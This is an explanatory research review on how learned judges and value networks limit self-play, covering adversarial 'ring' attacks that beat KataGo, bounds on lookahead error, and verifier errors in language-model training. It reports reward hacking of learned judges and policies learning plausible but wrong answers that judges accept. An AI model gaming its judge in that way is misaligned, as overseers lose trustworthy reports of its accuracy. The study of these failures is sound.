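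Human players could use the weakness too. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move.

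Comparing KataGo's estimates with those of similar programs would therefore not have revealed the error, which a much weaker human player would have caught.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023. But after more training against the defended versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

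Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

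| Program under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536) |

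Each row has a different attacker, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the defences. The May 2024 version had more defensive training than the December one but lost more often, probably because its attacker was better. The attackers of the three defended KataGo versions needed 9% to 26% of the computation that went into their targets.

All the attackers in the table used rings, which varied in size and in the stones inside them. A human player would find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defended networks did not generalise well from one to the next. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker from outside those rounds, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, then won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. It won only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks much harder.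 The defence also weakened ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games.

Another attacker exploited an error unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move. In comments on the post *Beyond the Board* (2024), Wu reported that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's estimates in these positions, although the rule is one of the network's inputs. The rule almost never affects the result in ordinary play. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, which Wu says is why search corrects it more easily than the ring error.

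The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is the likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent with the same habits does little to push a program into unfamiliar positions. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the weakness in a convolutional network they had trained on a million human games, without self-play. Using positions from 24 existing games by the ring attacker, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 70% against this network and 24% against a version with transformer layers mixed in. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, though new attackers had defeated the other defences. Large, vulnerable rings are also rare in human games, so the common cause may be that both kinds of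 training data contained too few of them.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal the weakness

Wu estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. If one training position in 10,000 contains such a ring, and the value network's squared error there is 3.92, these positions add only 0.0004 to the average error. That is less than 0.2% of the original AlphaGo's test error of 0.234, too small to notice in a test or to influence training much. But the same network is wrong in nearly every game against an attacker who always steers towards a ring.

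Training on exact results therefore makes a judge reliable only where the training games provide enough examples. Elsewhere, its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, as KataGo's 99% estimates showed. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attackers, or using methods that maintain a population of different players, but they did not test either.

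Even so, each of these errors led to a lost game, which the rules scored correctly however confident KataGo had been. The attackers could learn from those results, and so could KataGo once Wu added ring positions to self-play. Within two months, he reported that its estimates for many such positions had changed greatly, with no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

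## Theory: why the judge limits self-play

KataGo could correct its error about rings because the rules kept scoring finished games correctly. According to reinforcement learning theory, an error in the value estimate shrinks as a program looks further ahead, but an error in the final score remains at any depth.

### How lookahead shrinks an error in the value estimate

The standard theorems concern tasks with a discount γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.35. Suppose a value function V is wrong by at most ε in any position. One step of exact lookahead replaces its estimate for a position with the largest value, over all legal moves, of

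reward for the move + γ·V(next position)

The rewards are exact, so each of these sums is wrong by at most γε. Taking the largest sum cannot increase the error, because two lists that differ by at most γε in every entry have maxima that differ by at most γε. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the full proof. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) has a version for competitive games, where D steps of exact lookahead reduce the largest error to γ^D·ε. At γ = 0.9, about a third of the error remains after ten steps and about an eighth after twenty.

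Play improves as well. According to a theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020), a policy that looks H steps ahead, with an exact model of the task and an exact search, falls short of perfect play by at most

2γ^H·ε / (1 − γ^H)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.18 for one step, 0.011 for ten and 0.003 for twenty.

Self-play builds each new policy on value estimates for the last one, so errors can accumulate. Howard proved in 1960 that if the values are exact, each round of policy iteration gives a policy at least as good as the one before. If the values are wrong by up to ε and the program looks one step ahead, each round multiplies the policy's shortfall from optimal play by at most the discount factor γ, but can add up to 2γε/(1 − γ). In the long run, the shortfall is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², the classical bound for approximate policy iteration. With γ = 0.9 and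 ε = 0.01, this bound is 1.8, ten times the bound for using the estimate once.

Deeper search helps here too, but exact search soon requires too much computation. With 200 legal moves per turn, looking three moves ahead in Go means examining 8 million sequences. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that greater depth reduces the number of training rounds but increases the computation in each one, and that sampled methods such as Monte Carlo tree search avoid this exponential growth. However, these methods only approximate the exact search that the bounds assume.

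### Why the bounds do not apply directly to AlphaZero

A win in Go is worth the same at move 60 as at move 260, so AlphaZero has no discount. With γ = 1, γ^D is 1 at every depth and the denominator of both limits on play is zero. Exact lookahead still can't increase the largest error, but it reduces that error only if the search reaches finished games or positions that the network evaluates more accurately. This fits KataGo's behaviour with rings, where its estimates changed only when the search came close to the capture.

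The bounds also use the largest error in any position, no matter how rare the position is. KataGo's misjudgment of rings would by itself put ε close to its maximum, although the network was accurate nearly everywhere else.

Another difficulty is that a network moves only part of the way towards the search's choices in each update. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) proved in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that such a partial step can make a policy worse when the lookahead is deeper than one move, even if all the values are exact. In their example, a policy that never steps onto a tightrope earns nothing, and lookahead finds the better plan of stepping on and walking across. If the policy moves only halfway towards that plan, it steps onto the rope half the time, then hesitates half the time and falls. This is worse than staying on the ground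 if the penalty for falling is large enough.

AlphaZero avoids one problem by training its value network on final results, so its targets contain no old value estimates. Many other methods play m moves and then use the old value estimate for the rest of the game. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) showed that combining such targets with a search of depth h can multiply the largest error by as much as γ^m + γ^h, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and m = h = 5, this multiplier is 1.18, so the error can grow. The paper's fix is to use the values that the search has already computed just below the starting position.

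Deeper search can even lead to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that researchers found artificial games with this property in the 1980s. Later work linked the effect to many moves per position, neighbouring positions with unrelated values, and evaluations with only a few possible values. It is uncommon in real games, though it occurs in some parts of chess.

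Lookahead has worked much better for AlphaZero than the worst-case bounds guarantee. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the program's strength mainly to the search during play, which corrects the trained network's flaws. It treats each lookahead as a step of Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations. The survey for economists illustrates this speed with a model of economic growth, where policy iteration, which also amounts to Newton's method, needed 11 rounds and repeated one-step lookahead needed 567.

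But all these results take the rewards as given, and speed is useful only if the program is solving the right equation. If a learned judge scores the finished work, even a search that reaches the end relies on the judge's score, including any error in it.

### The gap between judged and true accuracy

Let a be the share of a policy's answers that are right, FPR the judge's false-positive rate and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a·(1 − FNR) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)·FPR wrongly. Subtracting the true accuracy a from the total gives

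judged accuracy − true accuracy = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR

Suppose 20% of the answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of those.

| False-positive rate | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Judged minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.8% | 96% | −1.2 points |
| 0.2 | 34% | 53% | +14 points |
| 0.9 | 90% | 20% | +70 points |

In the last row, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information.

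A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. If half of the answers are right, and the judge rejects 30% of the right answers and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the errors cancel out and the gap is zero, but 30% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses the formula to identify where self-play is most vulnerable. FPR can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. The gap can be at most 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. This bound is simple arithmetic when a is the policy's current accuracy. It is falsifiable, as Zhou claims, only when a is the accuracy before training, because it then assumes that training will not lower accuracy. That assumption failed in a language-model experiment by Moya, Thornley and Lin, whose analysis of training appears below.

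### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual argument for learned judges is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. A person who tries the primes in order has to test 24 of them to find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but can check that answer with one multiplication. A model might therefore recognise good answers that it rarely produces, and improve by training on them.

Researchers call the possible improvement the generation–verification gap. One simple measure is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which works out as

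a·(1 − a)·(1 − FNR − FPR) / (share of answers accepted)

In the middle row of the table, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.34, or 33 points. It is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so even a mediocre judge seems to be enough.

Repeating the process seems to strengthen the argument. If the policy learns to reproduce the accepted answers and the judge's error rates stay the same, the ratio of right to wrong answers grows by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in each round. Over three rounds, accuracy rises from 20% to 53%, then 84%, then 96%.

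This calculation assumes that the judge makes fresh, random mistakes in every round. Suppose instead that it always accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers. After one round, the policy's only remaining wrong answers are ones the judge accepts, so the false-positive rate is 100% and accuracy stays at 53% however many rounds follow. Real judges probably fall between these cases, but a systematic flaw in a judge limits self-play far more than random mistakes at the same rate.

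The factoring example also depends on the answer containing everything needed to check it. A claim that a drug is safe for ten years of use doesn't contain the observations needed to check it, and a judge can't get them by reading the claim more carefully. Debate, in which another model argues against the claim, may expose a bad inference but can't supply those observations.

Even when a check takes little compute, a model may not carry it out. A judge that reads a finished solution can score how convincing it looks instead of working through it. Zhou argues that this happens in much of reasoning, where recognising a plausible answer is easier than verifying it.

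### A judge that answers first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the policy's answer, and accept only if the two match exactly. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it has reached the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most its error rate on the problems the policy got wrong. If it solves 93% of those, the rate is at most 7%, and usually lower because two wrong answers need not be the same.

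The bound is valid, but the judge's 93% solve rate has to be measured on the problems the policy fails on. Suppose a judge fails on 70 of 1,000 problems and the policy fails on 100. If their failures are unrelated, the judge also fails on about 7 of the policy's 100 failures, and the limit is 7%. If the two models learned from similar data and the judge fails on 60 of those 100, the limit rises to 60%, although the judge still solves 93% of all problems. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

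This judge also loses the supposed advantage of checking over solving, because it has to solve every problem itself. On problems where it finds the right answer only 5% of the time, it will reject most of the right answers that a better policy finds. Zhou reports that answering first made the weakest judge less reliable on coding problems. The method can therefore train a weak policy to match a strong solver, but gives little reward for surpassing it.

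Exact matching also limits the judge to tasks where correct answers agree, as when two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem end in the same number. Two good research proposals may have nothing in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or to executable tests before reading the answer, but leaves this for future work. The bound would no longer follow if the judge used criteria, because a wrong answer could satisfy an incomplete list.

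### Pooling several judges

Zhou's other main proposition concerns panels of judges. It assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal, an answer's plausibility, that each is more likely to accept as plausibility rises, and that their decisions are otherwise independent. The panel may combine the verdicts by any rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Under these assumptions, the panel is also more likely to accept as plausibility rises. If some wrong answers are so plausible that every judge is nearly certain to accept them, the panel is nearly certain to accept them too.

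Suppose three judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones, and half of the policy's wrong answers are of each kind. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If the judges' errors were fully independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But if their errors are independent only within each kind of answer, all three accept a wrong answer 36.5% of the time, because they all tend to accept the plausible ones. A majority vote accepts 50%, the same as a single judge. Once the policy has learned to write only plausible wrong answers, all three judges accept 73% of them, and a majority vote accepts 97%.

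The argument's weak point is its assumption that the judges share a single signal, plausibility. Zhou found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between three judges' acceptances of wrong answers, so plausibility alone may not explain much of their disagreement. The proposition does not apply to a panel in which one member runs the code or looks up the cited theorem, because that member's verdict depends on more than how the answer reads. It does explain why adding more judges of the same kind can help less than expected, as with the Go programs that shared KataGo's blind spot.

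### When training moves towards accepted errors

The formulas so far show how much damage a judge's errors can do, but not whether training will move towards those errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied this question in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks score a language model's answers. They assume that the checker never changes and accepts every right answer, and that training follows the exact gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest.

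Let p be the share of all answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. True accuracy is then p·(1 − q). Since training raises p, accuracy falls only when

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

Suppose p is 0.50 and q is 0.40, so accuracy is 30%. If a training step raises p to 0.52 and q to 0.43, accuracy falls to 29.6% even though the reward rises.

The checker gives right answers and accepted errors the same reward, but their proportions still change. Moya and colleagues identify two causes. First, accepted errors add to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more strongly as their share grows. The second cause, which they call leakage, depends on what the answers have in common. If right answers tend to be more fluent than rejected ones, and accepted errors are the most fluent of all, training that favours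 right answers over rejected ones will favour accepted errors even more. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and outweigh the first effect.

The paper's smallest example has one question and three possible answers, one right, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. The policy has a separate adjustable score for each. Whichever accepted answer starts out more common grows relative to the other. If the right answer starts at 20% and the accepted error at 30%, the equations predict that the right answer will first rise to about 28%, because both accepted answers gain from the rejected one. The right answer starts to decline once the checker accepts about 85% of answers. Early progress therefore doesn't guarantee later progress, and stopping at the right time would require knowing the true accuracy.

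Moya and colleagues found similar patterns in simulated tasks where a policy sees a situation and chooses one response. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, accuracy fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising. The 30% case shows that accepted errors can come to dominate even when they start as a minority, unlike in the example with three answers. Neural networks share parameters between answers, so they need not behave as in the simplest case.

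### What audits can fix

A developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the checker accepts wrong answers. Imagine two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both. Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor that sees only this record can tell the worlds apart, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. These limits apply to guarantees that must hold in every possible case. A developer who knows something else about the task, such as how a program should behave on an untested input, can rule out some of those cases.

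An audit provides the missing information by determining whether an accepted answer is right. Moya and colleagues use the results to push the policy away from the errors found. They first remove any part of this correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Acceptance then grows at the same immediate rate as it would without the correction, so any reduction in accepted errors becomes an equal gain in right answers.

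The guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces, a correction strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward, and a limit on that pull. The share of accepted errors then decays towards a level that is lower when the correction is stronger. Most developers lack the resources to audit every accepted answer, but random audits can estimate the same correction. If a developer audits a quarter of the accepted answers and gives each error it finds four times the weight, the estimate is right on average, though noisier. In the language-model experiment, auditing a quarter worked almost as well as auditing everything.

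Audits work less well if the checker also rejects right answers, because true accuracy can then fall even as the checker accepts fewer wrong ones. Audits also require someone to know the right answers in the audited cases, which is the hard part in an open domain. Once the results guide training, those cases are no longer held out, so the developer needs a separate set to measure whether the correction worked.

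### Other explanations of the bottleneck

Some researchers think the main obstacle is the difficulty of the tasks rather than the quality of the judge. Even a perfect judge doesn't help if the tasks are too easy or too hard, because a model that always succeeds or always fails gets the same reward for every answer and can't learn from comparing them. The formula for the generation–verification gap includes this effect as the factor a·(1 − a), which is zero when the accuracy a is 0% or 100%. The quality of the judge is a separate factor, 1 − FNR − FPR, and the gap is zero if either factor is zero.

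In Go, the opponent provides suitable tasks automatically, but a language model has to invent its own, and it tends to repeat itself. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) generated sets of 1,000 tasks and measured how many distinct kinds each set effectively contained. Without examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 produced only about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. A model that practises so few kinds of task will soon run out of things to learn, however accurate its judge is. Starting from a whole existing dataset gave the best result, about 29 kinds.

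Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPADE* that a model has no more information when it sets a task than when it solves one, so self-play without outside material can't pose challenges beyond the model's own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors. In their system, one model uses documents from a large text collection to write tasks as small interactive programs, each with its own scoring code and a hint, and then tries to solve them. Its reward for setting a task is the difference between its scores with and without the hint. A task it solves 30% of the time alone and 80% with the hint earns 0.5, while a trivial or impossible one earns nothing.

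AlphaZero's two players also had identical knowledge, and they improved far beyond human level. Neither knew who would win, so the result of each game was new information. Similarly, what SPADE's model learns from its tasks depends on the scoring code. The computer runs that code exactly, but the model wrote it. A task could earn a high reward if its scoring rule is wrong and its hint gives away the wrong answer the rule expects. Better tasks therefore still need a sound judge.

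Yu and colleagues emphasize the judge more. They cite a "verifier's law", according to which progress in self-play depends largely on how easily the results can be verified. They found that existing studies mostly concern tasks with exact checkers, but this is weak evidence for the law, since researchers may choose such tasks because they are easier to score. In one set of self-training runs they report, a model's average mathematics score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds brought little gain or a loss. They suggest that errors in the model's own labels had accumulated, though a shortage of new tasks could produce a similar plateau.

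A more radical proposal is for models to learn from their own interactions with an environment and the rewards it returns. Liu and colleagues credit this idea to David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton (2025). It is appealing because the yield of a chemical reaction, for example, does not depend on how persuasive the proposal for it was. An experiment could determine the reward, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, and its result could contain information that neither the policy nor any judge had.

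Using a measurement as the judge works best when it captures the quality that matters, but many measurements capture only part of it. A drug can lower blood pressure without prolonging life, and a policy rewarded for lower blood pressure would learn to produce that, whether or not patients lived longer. Yu and colleagues point out that no one has settled how to reward novelty or scientific impact, and that feedback in research is sparse and slow. If a result takes two years, developers will want a learned judge to predict it in the meantime. That judge would have the same role as AlphaZero's value network, but it would be corrected by far fewer real outcomes than the millions of finished games that AlphaZero could play.

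## Attempts to use value networks and tree search in language models

A language model can learn from plenty of real outcomes in competition mathematics, because a program can quickly compare each final answer with the known one. If AlphaZero's mechanism works on text anywhere, it should work there, and most attempts to transfer it have used mathematics problems. Some succeeded, but one of the most common training methods for reasoning models uses neither a value network nor tree search.

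### Moves and positions in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of around 100,000. That vocabulary allows 10 billion two-token sequences, whereas Go's 200 legal moves allow 40,000 two-move sequences. A single token also makes a poor move because adding a word such as "the" rarely changes a solution's chance of success. If a move is a whole line of working, each choice matters more, but the number of possible moves has no practical limit, and lines with the same meaning but different wording count as different moves.

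Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools, explained in the May 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* why AlphaZero's tree search is hard to apply to language models. AlphaZero's selection rule depends on each move's visit count, N, so the search has to visit the same moves many times. A language model that samples a new line of reasoning will almost never produce the same line twice, so N stays at 0 or 1 and the search has nothing to average. Jang also suspects that the rule would be too greedy, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

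A program can make repeat visits possible by sampling a few continuations and choosing only among those, but the sample may leave out a step the solution needs. If the model would write that step 2% of the time, a tree that keeps eight continuations includes it in only 15% of cases. In the other 85%, more searching below those eight will not find it. If the problem needs two such steps, the chance that the tree includes both is about 2%.

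Partial answers are also hard to value. A Go position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, and a captured group stays captured. In text, a model can write "7 × 8 = 54", correct the error three lines later and still solve the problem. Another solution may have no errors so far but follow an approach that won't work. A judge of correctness would score the second solution higher, but a value network should score the first higher if the model writing them usually corrects its mistakes.

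### DeepSeek's failed attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into these problems while developing its reasoning model R1, and described them in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It tried a step judge, also called a process reward model, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether one was right. Labels from other models were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. DeepSeek concluded that training against such a judge inevitably leads to reward hacking. The judge was still good at picking the best of several finished answers, which gives the policy much less opportunity to adapt to the judge's flaws.

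DeepSeek's other attempt followed AlphaZero closely. Its researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then searched over those steps with the guidance of a pretrained value model. They trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, hoping that repeating the process would improve both. To keep the tree manageable, they limited the number of continuations at each point, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre options. They also struggled to train a value model that could evaluate partial answers finely enough to guide the search, which made continued improvement difficult.

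*DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for the tree search and cautions that these failures don't rule the methods out. It also reports that tree search with a pretrained value model can improve answers at inference time. But DeepSeek couldn't reproduce the cycle in which search improves the network and the network improves the next search.

### A value network compared with fresh rollouts

Developers were already using value networks to train language models, but without tree search. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, trains a value network alongside the policy and uses it to assign credit. If the estimated chance of success is 40% before a step and 70% after it, the step gets credit for the increase of 30 percentage points, and training makes the model more likely to take that step.

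*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate value networks' estimates were while training two small language models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. It measured the true value of a partial solution by letting the policy finish it 256 times and taking the share of correct final answers. On competition problems, the larger model's value network came within five percentage points of this figure in at most 65% of cases. For most of training, the network picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point at close to the chance rate.

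This network had trained well by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in results. The two findings may be compatible because a network can predict results well by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose the chance of success is about 90% on half of the problems and 10% on the rest, and that a good or bad step shifts it by five points. A network that only recognised the two kinds of problem would capture over 98% of the variance in the true chances. It would still be no use for credit assignment, which depends on the five-point shifts that separate good steps from bad ones.

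The value network's errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it had memorised typical opening steps and could not generalise to the more varied later ones. AlphaGo's first value network had also memorised its training games.

VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts, and estimates the value of a partial solution as the share of nine continuations that reach the right answer. These estimates are noisy but unbiased, and were within five points of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. Most of that accuracy must come from partial solutions that are almost certain to succeed or fail, because when the true value is exactly 50%, nine rollouts can't give an estimate within five points (four successes give 44% and five give 56%).

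VinePPO's better credit assignment led to better models, with the highest test accuracy on both datasets for both the smaller and the larger model. Its training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one. But it needed so many fewer steps that it reached PPO's best result in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger.

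This reverses the result from AlphaGo, where the value network was more accurate than rollouts with a crude, fast policy. VinePPO's rollouts use the same policy that is being trained, so on average they give exactly the value needed for training. But the computation required grows quickly with the length of the solution. For a solution with ten steps, nine rollouts from each step generate about as many tokens as 45 full solutions. For an answer of 32,768 tokens, the initial limit in R1's training, that would be about 1.5 million tokens to assign credit within one answer.

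### GRPO and the return to complete answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), avoids this cost by giving up on partial answers altogether. It samples a group of complete answers to the same question, scores each one, and gives answer i the credit

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

where r_i is the answer's own score. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Training therefore discourages a brilliant step in a failed solution and encourages a pointless detour in a successful one, and relies on many samples to average this out.

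The group's mean score estimates the question's value from rollouts, but only at the starting position. AlphaZero replaced rollouts with a value network, and GRPO does the opposite. The saving is large because the value network is typically as big as the policy, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Kazemnejad and colleagues put its memory needs at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The rollouts require no extra computation, since they are the answers the policy trains on anyway.

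DeepSeek used GRPO, with 16 answers per question, to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model learned to re-examine its steps and try other approaches within a single answer, so it did some of what a tree search does without building a tree.

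The scores came from fixed rules. A program checked mathematical answers against known ones and ran code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit them.

DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO suggests that PPO's trouble comes partly from how it uses its value network. A setting called λ controls how much a token's credit depends on the real final score rather than on the network's own later estimates. At the common default of 0.95, the weight of the final score shrinks by 5% with each token, so 100 tokens before the end it is 0.6%. In DeepSeek's test on competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at this setting. With λ = 1, which gives the final score full weight at every token, PPO nearly caught up. AlphaZero likewise trains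 its value estimates directly on the final result.

### rStar-Math: search with code and known answers

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as DeepSeek's report, describes a tree search for mathematics that did improve its own models over repeated rounds. One small language model proposes the steps, and a second, trained to judge steps, guides the search (surveyed in *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025). Each step consists of an explanation in words and Python code, which the program runs. Starting from 747,000 problems, Guan and colleagues ran four rounds of searching for solutions and retraining both models on them. With search, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 90.0% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, up from 58.8% for the model they started with, and solved 53.3% of the AIME problems.

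Running the code removes steps that fail to execute, but it can't show that a step makes sense. If a problem asks how many pairs can be formed from five people, code that computes 5 × 4 = 20 runs without error, although the answer is 10. Comparing the result with the known final answer catches that mistake. The step judge therefore learns from data filtered by two exact but incomplete checks. Both depend on the problem being computational, and few steps in a legal argument come with code to run.

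A model can also reach such scores by writing one long answer, without tree search. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size to imitate R1's long answers, and it scored 92.8% on a 500-problem version of MATH and 55.5% on the AIME. That model learned from a far larger one, while Guan and colleagues had no stronger teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that their search was redundant.

### AlphaProof: a language with legal moves

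*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the text-based system most similar to AlphaZero. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, which removes most of the obstacles to tree search. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Lean tries to execute each tactic and returns the new position, which lists the established facts and the remaining goals. The set of possible tactics is still open-ended, so AlphaProof samples a limited number from its policy and samples more along the most important paths.

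Each tactic subtracts one point, so the value of a position is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts, so if one goal needs three more tactics and another needs seven, the value is −7. A single network with 3 billion parameters both suggests tactics and estimates this value.

Unlike Go, mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play can reach every problem. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate about 1 million natural-language problems into about 80 million formal ones, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each. Mistranslated problems were still useful for training, because Lean could check proofs of them just as strictly. People wrote the formal statements of the test problems by hand, because those had to preserve the original meaning.

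When Hubert and colleagues raised AlphaProof's search computation per problem from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's specialised chips, the share solved rose by more than 10 percentage points on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on a university-level test. Letting AlphaProof train on variants of the problem it was trying to solve added a further 15 points. Training also made the search more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, more than earlier versions solved with far more search. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver-medal score, although this took days of computation.

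These figures show the combined benefit of search and training and do not isolate the contribution of the value estimate. An error in that estimate could only waste time. If AlphaProof overrates a hopeless line, it runs simulations there and finds nothing, but the error cannot make Lean accept a false proof.

### Value models in 2026

Several groups have returned to value models since. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopted two earlier remedies, pretraining the value model and setting λ to 1, and found them insufficient. It proposes a value model that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. It also notes that the value of a partial solution changes whenever the policy does, a difficulty that judges of finished answers don't have. The same half-finished solution might be worth 30% early in training and 60% later, so the value model has to keep relearning its estimates. *Le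 Critique* (2026) explores privileged value functions, which receive information during training that the policy lacks.

GRPO's group average may not fully replace a value network. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that such averages generally can't replace one for assigning credit over time. It also notes that PPO and an even simpler method work unexpectedly well on language models, so GRPO's success can't come only from how it compares answers. One possible reason is that a pretrained model already takes sensible steps most of the time and needs less precise credit than a network that starts from random weights.

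Search is returning in other forms. MiniMax's *MaxProof* applies evolutionary search to written proofs and checks them with a learned verifier instead of Lean. Jang considers the question open. He expects researchers to return to lookahead, perhaps in a different form from AlphaGo's, and thinks it suits mathematics better than something like a business negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and see which paths look promising.

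### Errors in the value and errors in the final check

The difference between a bad value estimate and a bad final check matters for assigning credit as well as for lookahead. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With the correct estimate of 0.5, right answers get a credit of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. If the estimate is too high by 0.3, the credits become +0.2 and −0.8. The gap between them is still 1, and with λ = 1 the average direction of training provably stays the same, though estimating it takes more samples. If instead the final check accepts the wrong answer, both answers get the same credit, and training cannot favour the right one, however many samples it uses.

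This helps to explain why R1-Zero could improve so much without a value network, and why PPO still trained useful models with a network that ranked next steps barely better than chance. Tree search depends more on an accurate value estimate, because the estimate affects which answers the program finds. DeepSeek's search stalled partly for that reason. AlphaProof had both a workable estimate and an exact check, and rStar-Math had exact checks for final answers and partial checks for the steps.

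The successes in mathematics with fixed rules or Lean therefore don't show whether a value estimate can be good when only a learned judge scores the final result, as in an open domain. VinePPO's method would run there unchanged, but its nine rollouts would give an unbiased estimate of the judge's score, not of correctness. A step that made the judge more likely to accept a wrong answer would earn credit as a good move.

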